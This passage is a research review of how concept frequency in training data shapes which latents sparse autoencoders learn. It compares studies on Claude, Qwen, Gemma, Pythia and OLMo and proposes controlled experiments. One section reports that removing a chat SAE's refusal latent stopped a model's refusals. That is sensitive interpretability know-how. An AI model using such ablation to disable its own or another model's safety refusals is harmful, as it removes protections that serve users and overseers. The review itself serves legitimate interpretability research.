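Large and small dictionaries also had high error on mostly the same tokens. Multiplying a small dictionary's error on each token by a single constant predicted much of the variation in a larger dictionary's error. If larger dictionaries mainly reduced error on a few tokens by adding the concepts those tokens contained, this prediction should be less accurate.

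These results are evidence against the idea that SAE error consists mostly of rare features that a larger dictionary would recover. They are weak evidence about any particular rare feature, since a concept that occurs once per million tokens had only about a 22% chance of appearing in the sample. The nonlinear error could also include features too rare for any of the dictionaries tested. These models have fewer than 5,000 dimensions, so a single matrix can't cleanly separate one rare feature from the many others that overlap it.

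### What a change of text should do

Suppose a concept has frequency $p$ in general text and $q$ in text about its own subject. If subject text makes up a share $s$ of the SAE's training text, the concept's SAE-data frequency is

$$(1-s)\,p + s\,q.$$

If a concept occurs once per 10 million tokens of general text and once per 100,000 tokens of text on its subject, making subject text 10% of the training mix raises the concept's frequency about 11-fold. By the $1/N$ threshold, the concept would then need a dictionary of about 0.9 million alive latents instead of 10 million. Concepts that appear only in the general text would become 10% rarer.

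The September 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* describes an attempt to recover missing concepts about biological weapons from Claude 3 Sonnet. The dictionary of 34 million latents had few that were specific to the subject, and the most relevant ones concerned materials for making dangerous or illegal things in general, including bombs and recreational drugs. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues added synthetic text about biological weapons to the SAE's training mix and trained again. The latent that best predicted harmful biology prompts now responded to text about modifying pathogens, and another important one concerned the spread of viral particles.

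The frequency view predicts this result, because only the SAE's training text changed and the language model stayed the same. But the report is informal and doesn't give the amount of added text or the size of the new dictionary, so it can't be used to test whether the threshold is correct.

### Web text and chat text

Kissane and colleagues (2024) made a more controlled comparison in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*. They trained two SAEs for Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model. They trained one on the Pile, which is mostly web and reference text, and the other on LmSys-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations with chatbots. Both SAEs had 32,768 latents and used 400 million tokens, with identical training settings.

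The researchers looked for a refusal latent. Earlier work had identified a refusal direction, the average difference between the model's activations at the end of harmful instructions and at the end of harmless ones. One latent from the chat SAE approximated this direction better than 32 latents from the Pile SAE. Removing that latent's writing direction from the activations also stopped refusals more effectively than removing the closest direction from the Pile SAE.

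The Pile SAE's closest latent seemed to represent general references to harm. It often fired on words such as "terrorists", whereas the chat SAE's latent fired mostly at the end of a harmful request. Kissane and colleagues suspect that the Pile contains plenty of harmful text but few harmful instructions, so an SAE with 32,768 latents gains little from giving the instructions their own latent. They did not count how often harmful text or harmful instructions appear in the Pile.

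Each SAE was better on its own kind of text:

| Training text | Variance explained on chat | L0 on chat | Variance explained on the Pile | L0 on the Pile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 81.2% | 57 | 74.2% | 71 |
| The Pile | 75.4% | 75 | 80.8% | 63 |

The chat SAE's advantage on refusal therefore came with worse performance elsewhere, as expected if concepts compete for a fixed number of latents. The experiment used only one SAE per dataset, so chance could explain some of the difference. But the gap between one latent and more than 32 is large, and an SAE trained on only 100 million tokens of chat instructions also reconstructed the refusal direction better than the Pile SAE did.

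Another drawback of very narrow text might be that it contains so few concepts that the SAE uses its spare latents to split them. This was a guess in the comments on *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, in reply to a reader who asked about training only on examples of refusal.

### Selecting text by retrieval

Large amounts of text on one subject can be hard to find. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) started with a small seed sample and searched a general corpus for similar documents. For physics, they used 9,200 tokens from physics papers to select 13.9 million tokens from OpenWebText. They then continued training a general 16,384-latent SAE for Gemma 2B on the selected text.

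The study compared several ways of selecting documents. BM25, a standard search formula, ranks documents by the words they share with the seed and gives rarer words more weight. Dense retrieval uses a text-embedding model to select the documents whose vectors are closest to the seed's. A further step reranked the results by whether training on a document would change the SAE's weights in the same direction as training on the seed.

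At the same L0, Gemma predicted physics text better using reconstructions from the specialised SAEs than from an SAE that had continued training on all of OpenWebText. Dense retrieval worked better than BM25, especially on physics text in a different format from the seed, and reranking helped only a little.

To measure coverage of rare concepts, the researchers listed the ten tokens whose scores each latent raised most. The lists for the SAE trained on text from dense retrieval included more of the rare physics tokens. This is weaker evidence that the SAE recovered a concept than finding a latent dedicated to it, because a latent can raise the score of a rare word without firing mainly on the concept the word names.

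Their other main test used a classifier that predicted whether a biography described a professor or a nurse. The training examples were all male professors and female nurses, so the classifier had learned to rely on gender. Removing gender-related latents raised accuracy on the worst-served group to 76.0% with general SAEs and 88.5% with specialised ones. Retraining the classifier afterwards brought these figures to 89.0% and 89.5%. The test shows that training SAEs on subject text can give finer control, but it isn't evidence about rare concepts, because gender is common in biographies.

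### A loss that emphasises badly reconstructed tokens

Even within the selected physics text, training favours the most frequent concepts. Muhamed and colleagues therefore replaced the average loss over a batch of $N$ examples with a tilted loss:

$$\tilde{L} = \frac{1}{t}\log\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{tL_i}\Big).$$

Here $L_i$ is the ordinary SAE loss on example $i$, and $t$ controls how much weight high-loss examples get. The objective is close to the average loss when $t$ is near zero and close to the loss of the worst example when $t$ is very large.

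In a batch of 100 tokens, suppose 99 have a loss of 1 and one has a loss of 3. Under the ordinary loss, the badly reconstructed token has 1% of the influence on training. With $t = 1$ it has about 7%, and with $t = 3$ about 80%.

The first test of the tilted loss used a very small language model and an SAE with only 64 latents. The tilted loss reduced the largest errors and the error on rare tokens, but slightly raised the average error. In the physics SAEs, a larger $t$ shifted coverage further towards rare tokens.

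Claude 3.5 Sonnet's descriptions of latents also more accurately predicted which new passages would activate them for the SAEs with a tilted loss than for the general baseline. Retrieval without the tilted loss did not bring this improvement.

The gain in explanations doesn't necessarily mean that more of the rare concepts had their own latents, since the tilted loss produced latents that fired more broadly. The loss also emphasises tokens with high error, whether or not they involve rare concepts. If extra latents can't fix the error on some of these tokens, as the results of Engels and colleagues suggest, a strong tilt will still use capacity on them.

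### Whether fine-tuning adds latents

A specialised SAE can reconstruct its subject better without gaining any new latents. Jacob Drori (2024), in *Domain-specific SAEs*, compared three ways of adapting SAEs for Gemma 2B to textbooks in subjects such as biology and mathematics, with 1 to 10 million tokens per subject:

- Continue training a general SAE on the textbooks.
- Train a new SAE, an eighth of the size, on the textbooks alone.
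- Train a new SAE of that smaller size on the general SAE's reconstruction errors, and add the two outputs together.

The first two methods were slightly better at preserving the model's predictions. But continued training hardly changed the general SAE's detecting directions. Its latents fired about as often as before on OpenWebText, and the text that activated them most supported the same interpretations. The SAE had adjusted its existing latents to fit the subject.

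The latents of the SAE trained on reconstruction errors were rarer in OpenWebText and less similar to those of the general SAE. In a blind comparison of 100 latents from each kind of new SAE, raters also judged the latents trained on errors more specific to mathematics. The general SAE already reconstructs what textbooks have in common with other writing, so the new latents can represent what is distinctive about textbooks.

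This makes the physics results harder to interpret, because Muhamed and colleagues also continued training a general SAE. Small changes to a latent's writing direction could alter which tokens it promotes while barely changing what it detects. Differences in the amount of text and the training settings could also explain why the two studies seem to disagree. Comparing the detecting directions before and after training on the physics text would show whether the latents came to detect different things.

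### More text of the same kind

Adding more text of the same kind leaves a concept's frequency unchanged but gives the SAE more examples of it. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with SAEs trained on 500 million, using four SAE designs and three language models. The text came from FineWeb, a public collection of web text.

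Reconstruction was only modestly worse than the reference at 5 million tokens and very close to it at 25 million. The latents took much longer to settle. The researchers paired latents by detecting direction and again by writing direction, and used Paulo and Belrose's standard to count which were shared.

| Gemma 2 2B design | Training tokens | Same partner in both pairings | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
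| ReLU | 5 million | 76% | 28% |
| ReLU | 25 million | 83% | 41% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85% | 47% |
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 67% | 2% |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80% | 17% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83% | 29% |

Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained from different seeds differ. If they still differed with unlimited text, the proportion of shared latents would not reach 100%. Ghosh and colleagues may have avoided part of that problem by starting their runs from the same weights. Two of their three example pairs have the same index number in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely otherwise. If the runs did start from the same weights, some of the agreement at 5 million tokens could come from latents that had not moved far from those weights.

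A shortage of examples of rare concepts can't explain most of the change. In a BatchTopK dictionary of 16,384 latents with 80 active per token, the average latent fires about 24,000 times in 5 million tokens, so latents for fairly common concepts must also have been unstable. Training length may be part of the reason. The paper describes using each activation only once but also keeping the number of training steps fixed, and these two descriptions are hard to reconcile.

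The researchers also tried choosing varied activations instead of random ones. Their method repeatedly picks the activation farthest from those already chosen, so it takes fewer near-duplicates of common activations. It gave higher explanation scores than random sampling in 79% of comparisons but generally worse reconstruction. It also favours activations of unusual size. At 5 million tokens, the chosen activations were on average 29% larger than those in the full text, so the higher scores are not evidence that the method recovered rare concepts.

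### New examples and repeated ones

In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) separated the amount of text from the length of training. They fixed the number of activations that the SAE processed and varied how many were distinct, repeating the smaller sets up to 128 times. Most of their SAEs were BatchTopK dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B, trained on FineWeb.

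Explained variance rose with the number of distinct activations and then levelled off. In the longest runs, a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 latents needed 20 million distinct activations to come within half a percentage point of the best result, and one with 131,072 latents needed 160 million. Both work out to about 1,200 distinct activations per latent. Explained variance also levelled off on mathematical text and Python code, at 80 million and 40 million activations respectively, with about 32,000 latents.

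Repetition cannot supply a concept that the text lacks. If a concept occurs on a share $p$ of tokens, and the SAE's text has $U$ distinct tokens, the expected number of sightings is $pU$. If tokens were independent, the chance of no sightings at all would be

$$(1-p)^U \approx e^{-pU}.$$

The table gives the expected sightings for budgets from the studies above, along with the 8 billion tokens that Paulo and Belrose used.

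| Distinct tokens | Once per million | Once per 10 million | Once per billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 5 | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| 20 million | 20 | 2 | 0.02 |
| 500 million | 500 | 50 | 0.5 |
| 8 billion | 8,000 | 800 | 8 |

If its mentions were independent, a concept that occurs on average once per 10 million tokens would have a 14% chance of being absent from a sample of 20 million distinct tokens. The real chance is higher because mentions cluster, as in a passage about a coffee shop, which probably names it several times. If the concept appears twice in the sample and the SAE trains on the sample 64 times, it processes 128 mentions but only two distinct examples.

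Explained variance would not reveal that an SAE is missing rare concepts. Even if each missing concept ruined the reconstruction of every token on which it occurred, the SAE would have to miss about 5,000 concepts, each occurring once per million tokens, to lower explained variance by half a percentage point. Koriagin and colleagues show how much text an SAE needs for good average reconstruction, but it may need far more to recover rare concepts.

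The number of occurrences needed to learn a latent is unknown. In the Pythia dictionaries of *Position*, latents that fired fewer than 1,200 times in the training text matched poorly between runs. If 1,200 is a rough guide, learning a concept that occurs once per 10 million tokens of general text would take 12 billion tokens of that text. If the same concept occurs once per 100,000 tokens in text on its own subject, 120 million tokens of subject text would be enough.

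Training on more distinct text may also increase the absorption of general latents by specific ones. In the dictionaries of about 32,000 and 64,000 latents, absorption rose with the number of distinct activations. Ghosh and colleagues also found that SAEs trained on less text often had less absorption than the reference. The specific latents that cause absorption may need more examples to form than general ones do.

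### Which frequency the experiments vary

A concept's share of the SAE's text affects how well it competes for a latent, while the number of sightings affects whether the SAE can learn it at all. The experiments change these in different combinations:

| Comparison | Share of SAE text | Sightings | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding weapons text for Claude | Higher | Probably higher | Same |
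| Chat text instead of the Pile | Higher for refusal | Higher for refusal | Same |
| Physics text from retrieval | Higher for physics | Higher for physics | Same |
| More random text (Ghosh and colleagues) | Same | Higher | Same |
| More distinct activations (Koriagin and colleagues) | Same | More distinct ones | Same |

These experiments all vary the SAE's training text but not corpus frequency. The subject-specific experiments support the view that a concept's frequency in the SAE's training data affects whether it gets a latent, but they increase both the concept's share of that data and the number of times it appears. Researchers could separate the two by keeping the same passages about a concept and adding different amounts of unrelated text.

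In a comparison that comes closer to varying corpus frequency, Kissane and colleagues also trained SAEs on the base version of Qwen, which had not yet been trained as a chat assistant. An SAE trained on the base model's activations for chat text reconstructed the refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model's activations for the Pile. The SAE's training text thus mattered more than whether the model had been trained to refuse. But chat training changes much more than how often a model encounters refusals. A cleaner test would be to train two language models on text that differs only in how often one concept occurs, then train an SAE for each on the same text.

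## Testing the frequency threshold against counts in open corpora

Training two language models on text that differs only in how often one concept occurs would be expensive. A cheaper test is to take a model whose training text is public, count how often each concept occurs in that text, and then train SAEs on text with different concept frequencies. Nobody outside Anthropic can run this test on Claude 3 Sonnet, because its training text is proprietary, and even Templeton and colleagues could not separate the effect of a concept's frequency in the model's training text from that of its frequency in the SAE's training data.

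### Open models and exact counts

Two families of models suit this test. The Pythia models, which have 70 million to 12 billion parameters, were trained on the Pile. Their developers released checkpoints, which are copies of each model saved during training. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (Izzo, 2026) explains that the order of the text is also reproducible, so researchers can work out which text a model had been trained on by each checkpoint. The OLMo models also come with checkpoints and published training text, which for the earlier versions is a collection called Dolma.

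Counting words in these collections used to require reading hundreds of billions of tokens. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) describes a search engine that avoids this with a suffix array, a list of every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. For the string "aabaca", the stretches from each letter to the end are sorted as "a", "aabaca", "abaca", "aca", "baca" and "ca". The first four begin with "a", so "a" occurs four times. Entries that begin with the same phrase are always next to each other, so the engine can count a phrase by finding only the first and last of them.

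Infini-gram indexes tokens instead of letters. It can count a phrase of any length in a collection of 1.4 trillion tokens in under 20 milliseconds on average. Public indexes cover the Pile, Dolma and two other large collections. Infini-gram can also retrieve the documents that contain a phrase, which is useful for assembling an SAE's training text.

Exact counts share the weaknesses of the string search in the completeness study, and they also miss paraphrases. Capitalised and plural forms are different token sequences, so researchers have to count each form and add the results. Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, notes that a single curly quotation mark can stop a sentence from matching. The OLMo-2 models in that study finished training on a separate mix of text that the index doesn't cover. An offline index can return nothing, which looks like a count of zero,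 so Nik Khah began each batch of searches with a sentence known to be in the index.

### The threshold in occurrences

The table applies the $1/N$ threshold from Claude's dictionaries to open models, where $N$ is the number of alive latents. It gives the number of occurrences that a frequency of $1/N$ implies in 300 billion tokens, about as many as the Pythia models trained on, and in a sample of 500 million tokens for training the SAE.

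| Alive latents | $1/N$ per million tokens | Occurrences in 300 billion tokens | Occurrences in 500 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 61 | 18 million | 31,000 |
| 32,768 | 31 | 9.2 million | 15,000 |
| 65,536 | 15 | 4.6 million | 7,600 |
| 1 million | 1 | 300,000 | 500 |
| 12 million | 0.08 | 25,000 | 42 |

Open dictionaries typically have sizes like those in the first three rows. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026), for example, uses a public dictionary of 32,768 latents for Pythia-70M. If the threshold from Claude applies to open dictionaries, they should have dedicated latents only for very common words. A place mentioned 100,000 times in the corpus would occur once per 3 million tokens, which is about 46 times too rare for a dictionary of 65,536 latents.

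As a rough estimate, if token frequencies in a vocabulary of 50,000 followed Zipf's law exactly, the threshold would fall near the 1,400th most common token for 16,384 latents and near the 5,700th for 65,536. Most of the latents would then have to subdivide the common tokens or represent something other than single tokens, such as phrases and grammatical patterns.

This prediction is easy to test. If a dictionary of 16,384 latents had dedicated latents for half of the words that occur five times per million tokens, the threshold would be about 12 times lower than the rule predicts. Even a 500-million-token sample of the SAE's training text would be large enough, because it contains thousands of occurrences of a word at the threshold. If such a word has no latent, competition from other concepts is a more likely explanation than a shortage of examples.

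### Existing evidence on frequency

Nobody appears to have published a test of SAE latents against exact counts in an open model's training text. The closest work on SAEs, by Cho and colleagues, compared GPT-2's single-token latents with token frequency, but GPT-2's training text isn't public. They found that some tokens are more likely than others to have such a latent, but that a token's share of the latents doesn't match its share of the text. Under their strict definition, only about 2% of the thousand most common tokens had a single-token latent in layer 0, so the results can't show where coverage reaches 50%.

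There is better evidence about how corpus frequency affects the model itself. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied factual relations such as the one between a country and its capital. For each relation, they used eight examples to estimate a single linear map from the model's representation of the subject (France) to the final activation vector from which it predicts the object (Paris). They tested the map by using it to edit one subject's representation so that the model would give another subject's answer, and they call the success rate of these edits causality.

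They also counted how often each subject and object appeared in the same training sequence. In the OLMo models, the correlation between these counts and causality was 0.82, compared with 0.66 for the subject's count alone and 0.59 for the object's. Causality was consistently above 0.9 for relations whose pairs had occurred together, on average, at least about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J (another model trained on the Pile) and 4,000 times for OLMo-1B.

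For the OLMo models, the required number of occurrences was about the same at every checkpoint, from 41 billion tokens to 2 trillion. A thousand occurrences is one per 41 million tokens at the earliest checkpoint and one per 2 billion at the last. The requirement therefore depended on how many times the pair had appeared in training, not on the pair's share of the text. An SAE's threshold, in contrast, should depend mainly on a concept's share, because the SAE has a fixed number of latents to divide among concepts.

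GPT-J's requirement of 2,000 is also less than 1/2,000 of the 4.6 million occurrences in the table for 65,536 latents. This fits the prediction from superposition theory that models represent many concepts too rare for their dictionaries to recover. The comparison exaggerates the gap, since a subject appears much more often overall than it does with one particular object. A linear map for a whole relation also differs from a direction for one concept, and the finding is a correlation between averages.

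For some rarer relations, a model can answer correctly without representing the relation linearly. OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars, although each star appeared with its constellation only about 21 times on average, but causality for this relation was 44%. An SAE learns directions, so it might miss such knowledge however large its dictionary is.

Merullo and colleagues also reversed the analysis and predicted word frequencies from how well the linear maps worked. They fitted their method to OLMo, then applied it to GPT-J, where its predictions for objects were within a factor of ten of the true count 65% of the time. The method could give rough frequencies for models with private training text, such as Llama and Gemma. It isn't precise enough to locate a threshold, though, because the thresholds for dictionaries of 16,384 and 131,072 latents differ by only a factor of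 eight.

### Whether models process rare tokens differently

A rare token might lack a latent because the model handles it by a different mechanism. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested this with exact token counts from the Pile. They divided whole-word tokens into frequency bands, each covering about a 3.5-fold range. Rare words tend to be longer and more often capitalised, so they used only lowercase words and matched word lengths across four bands. The task was to copy a word that had appeared earlier in a random sequence.

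For each band, they searched five Pythia models for a circuit, a small set of connections between components that is enough to perform the task. The circuits for rarer words were larger and contained different connections. But connections found in only one band also helped with words from the others. In models with more than 70 million parameters, a core of connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Much of the apparent difference came from the search method, which also found different circuits when they repeated it within a single band.

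The models thus seem to copy rare and common words in the same way over this roughly 150-fold range of frequencies. The result is only weak evidence about SAE dictionaries, because copying doesn't require knowing what a word means and the researchers didn't examine features inside the components. But it shows that a difference between two searches can easily be mistaken for an effect of frequency, and the same could happen with a difference between two SAEs.

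Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026) studied which parts of an activation a model uses in *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?* They took eight checkpoints from each of seven models, including three Pythia models and OLMo-1B, and broke down the activations with four older methods instead of SAEs. They then selected components for each of four goals, including reproducing the activations and preserving the model's predictions.

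Reproducing the activations typically required 73% of the available components. Preserving the predictions required only 6.6%, though this smaller set lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points and left about 96% of the activations' variance unexplained. The exact shares depend on how strongly the method penalises extra components. Bernas and colleagues did not relate the components to corpus counts. But if SAEs behave similarly, a concept could affect the model's predictions and still contribute too little to the activations for the SAE to learn a latent for it, however frequent the concept is.

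### Evidence from checkpoints

Checkpoints let researchers vary how often a model has seen a concept without changing the concept. In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) trained separate SAEs at seven checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. They used text from the Pile that the models had not seen in training, and matched latents between checkpoints by when they fired.

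New latents appeared about 40 times faster in the first 1% of training than later. In Pythia-160M, 43% of the latents that fired most broadly after 1,000 steps had a match at every later checkpoint, compared with 0.6% of the narrowest. A small group of long-lasting latents was especially important to the model's predictions.

We would expect this if models learned the most widely used features first, but the study covers only frequent latents. Stecher and colleagues counted a latent as alive only if it fired on at least 0.5% of tokens. The dictionaries for Pythia-160M had 49,152 latents with 32 active per token, so the average latent fired on 0.065% of tokens. A latent at the cut-off fires about 250 times as often as a concept at the $1/N$ threshold. Some latents may also have disappeared only because each checkpoint had a newly trained SAE, since even two SAEs for the same model differ.

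Reusing one dictionary at every checkpoint would avoid that problem but doesn't seem to work. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) fitted a dictionary to the weights that the fully trained Pythia-160M uses to score the next token. This dictionary failed to reconstruct the same weights at early checkpoints. After 1,000 steps, the long-lasting latents of Stecher and colleagues already fired on much the same tokens as at the end of training, but their writing directions were nearly random compared with their final ones. Researchers comparing checkpoints should therefore match latents by the tokens they fire on.

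### Crossing the two frequencies

A direct test needs some concepts that are common in the model's corpus but rare in the SAE's text, and others that are rare in the model's corpus but common in the SAE's text. Two SAE training texts would be enough. Suppose researchers use a Pythia model, a dictionary of 65,536 latents and 500 million tokens of text for each SAE. They choose 20 words that occur about 100 times per million tokens in the Pile and 20 that occur about once per million. The words are similar in length, and each has one main meaning. $pN$ is 6.6 for the common words, well above the threshold, and 0.066 for the rare ones, well below it.

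One SAE trains on a random sample of the Pile, in which both groups keep their natural frequencies. For the other, the researchers remove 99% of the passages that mention the common words and add passages that mention the rare ones, until the two groups have swapped frequencies. Each rare word has about 300,000 mentions in the Pile, so Infini-gram could find the 50,000 needed. If each passage is 128 tokens long and mentions its word once, the passages for all 20 rare words would take up about a quarter of the text. Everything else in the sample would become rarer, so the researchers should also track a group of words whose frequency they hold constant.

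The test also needs to check that the model represents each concept as a direction at the SAE's layer, because the SAE can't recover the concept otherwise. As the constellations show, the model's ability to answer questions about a concept is not enough evidence of this. A linear probe at that layer would test for a direction. The probe should work on passages that describe the concept without naming it, since otherwise it could succeed by detecting the word. Removing the probe's direction should also change the model's predictions about the concept, which would show that the model uses that direction.

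Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained with different random seeds learn different latents. Ghosh and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that more data can't guarantee the same dictionary unless the data determine a unique set of features and training finds it. The researchers should therefore train several SAEs on each text and report how often each word gets a latent. Running the same search on SAEs for Pythia's step 0 checkpoint, before the model has learned anything, would show how many latents come from the text alone.

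### What each view predicts

The first three columns of predictions concern the dictionary, and the last concerns the model.

| Where the concept is common | Concepts added in order of frequency | Common concepts subdivided | Common tokens mirrored | Superposition theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus and SAE text | One latent | Several narrow latents | A latent for the word | A strong direction |
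| Corpus only | No latent | Broader latents cover it | No latent for the word alone | A strong direction that the SAE misses |
| SAE text only | One latent | Several latents, if the model distinguishes variants | A latent for the word, even if the model doesn't know the concept | A direction that overlaps more with others, or none |
| Neither | No latent | Broader latents cover it | No latent for the word alone | A direction that overlaps more with others, or none |

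The first column gives the predictions if frequency in the SAE data determines the order. If corpus frequency determines it instead, the predictions for "corpus only" and "SAE text only" swap.

The three views largely agree about which words get a latent, so counting those words would distinguish between the two frequencies but not between the views. To test subdivision, researchers would have to count the latents for each common word in dictionaries of several sizes. To test whether latents mirror tokens, they could check whether a latent for "turnip" also fires on a description of turnips that doesn't use the word. If latents do mirror tokens, it shouldn't, and the SAEs for the step-0 model should have many of the same latents. Dooms and Wilhelm would also expect the rarer words to share latents with other tokens.

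Superposition theory's clearest prediction is that the probe's accuracy depends on corpus frequency and stays the same when the SAE's text changes. A word that occurs once per million tokens still appears 300,000 times in training, so the model probably represents it. Researchers would need much rarer words to find concepts that the model lacks. If a word had 3,000 mentions in the Pile and all of them went into the SAE's text, it would still occur only six times per million tokens there. That is below the threshold for 65,536 latents, so the researchers would have to write new passages containing the word.

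Researchers can also use an earlier checkpoint to test a model trained on few examples of a concept. After 1,000 steps, a Pythia model has been trained on about 2.1 billion tokens, including roughly 2,100 uses of a word that appears once per million tokens. Researchers could train one SAE on that checkpoint and another on the final one, using the same text with the word's frequency raised, so that the word is equally common in both SAEs' training data. If a latent for the concept appeared only at the final checkpoint, that would suggest that the model had to learn more about the concept first. The evidence would be indirect, because the rest of the model also changes between checkpoints.

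Another option is to compare two finished models, as Nik Khah did with 747 sentences from six novels. The sentences' counts in the Pile and the OLMo-2 corpus had a rank correlation of only 0.15. Within each novel, the model family whose corpus had more copies of a sentence predicted it only slightly better. The effect of repetition was much clearer for sentences with more than about 1,000 copies, but those were famous lines that are common in both corpora. Words common enough to get a latent may also be common in both corpora, which would leave little difference in frequency to study.

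Corpus frequency could also have a smaller effect that the swapped texts would not show. In experiments on strong superposition, the most frequent features had the longest vectors. If a common word's vector is twice as long as a rare word's, a latent for the common word removes up to four times as much squared error per occurrence. The common word could then get a latent at a quarter of the usual SAE-data frequency, or about 4 occurrences per million tokens instead of 15. Frequencies of 1 and 100 per million are too far from the threshold to reveal this difference.

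Training an SAE on a third text, in which both groups of words occur about 15 times per million tokens, would be a more sensitive test. If only frequency in the SAE's training text matters, roughly half the words in each group should get a latent. If frequency in the Pile also matters, the words that are common in the Pile should get latents more often than the rare ones.
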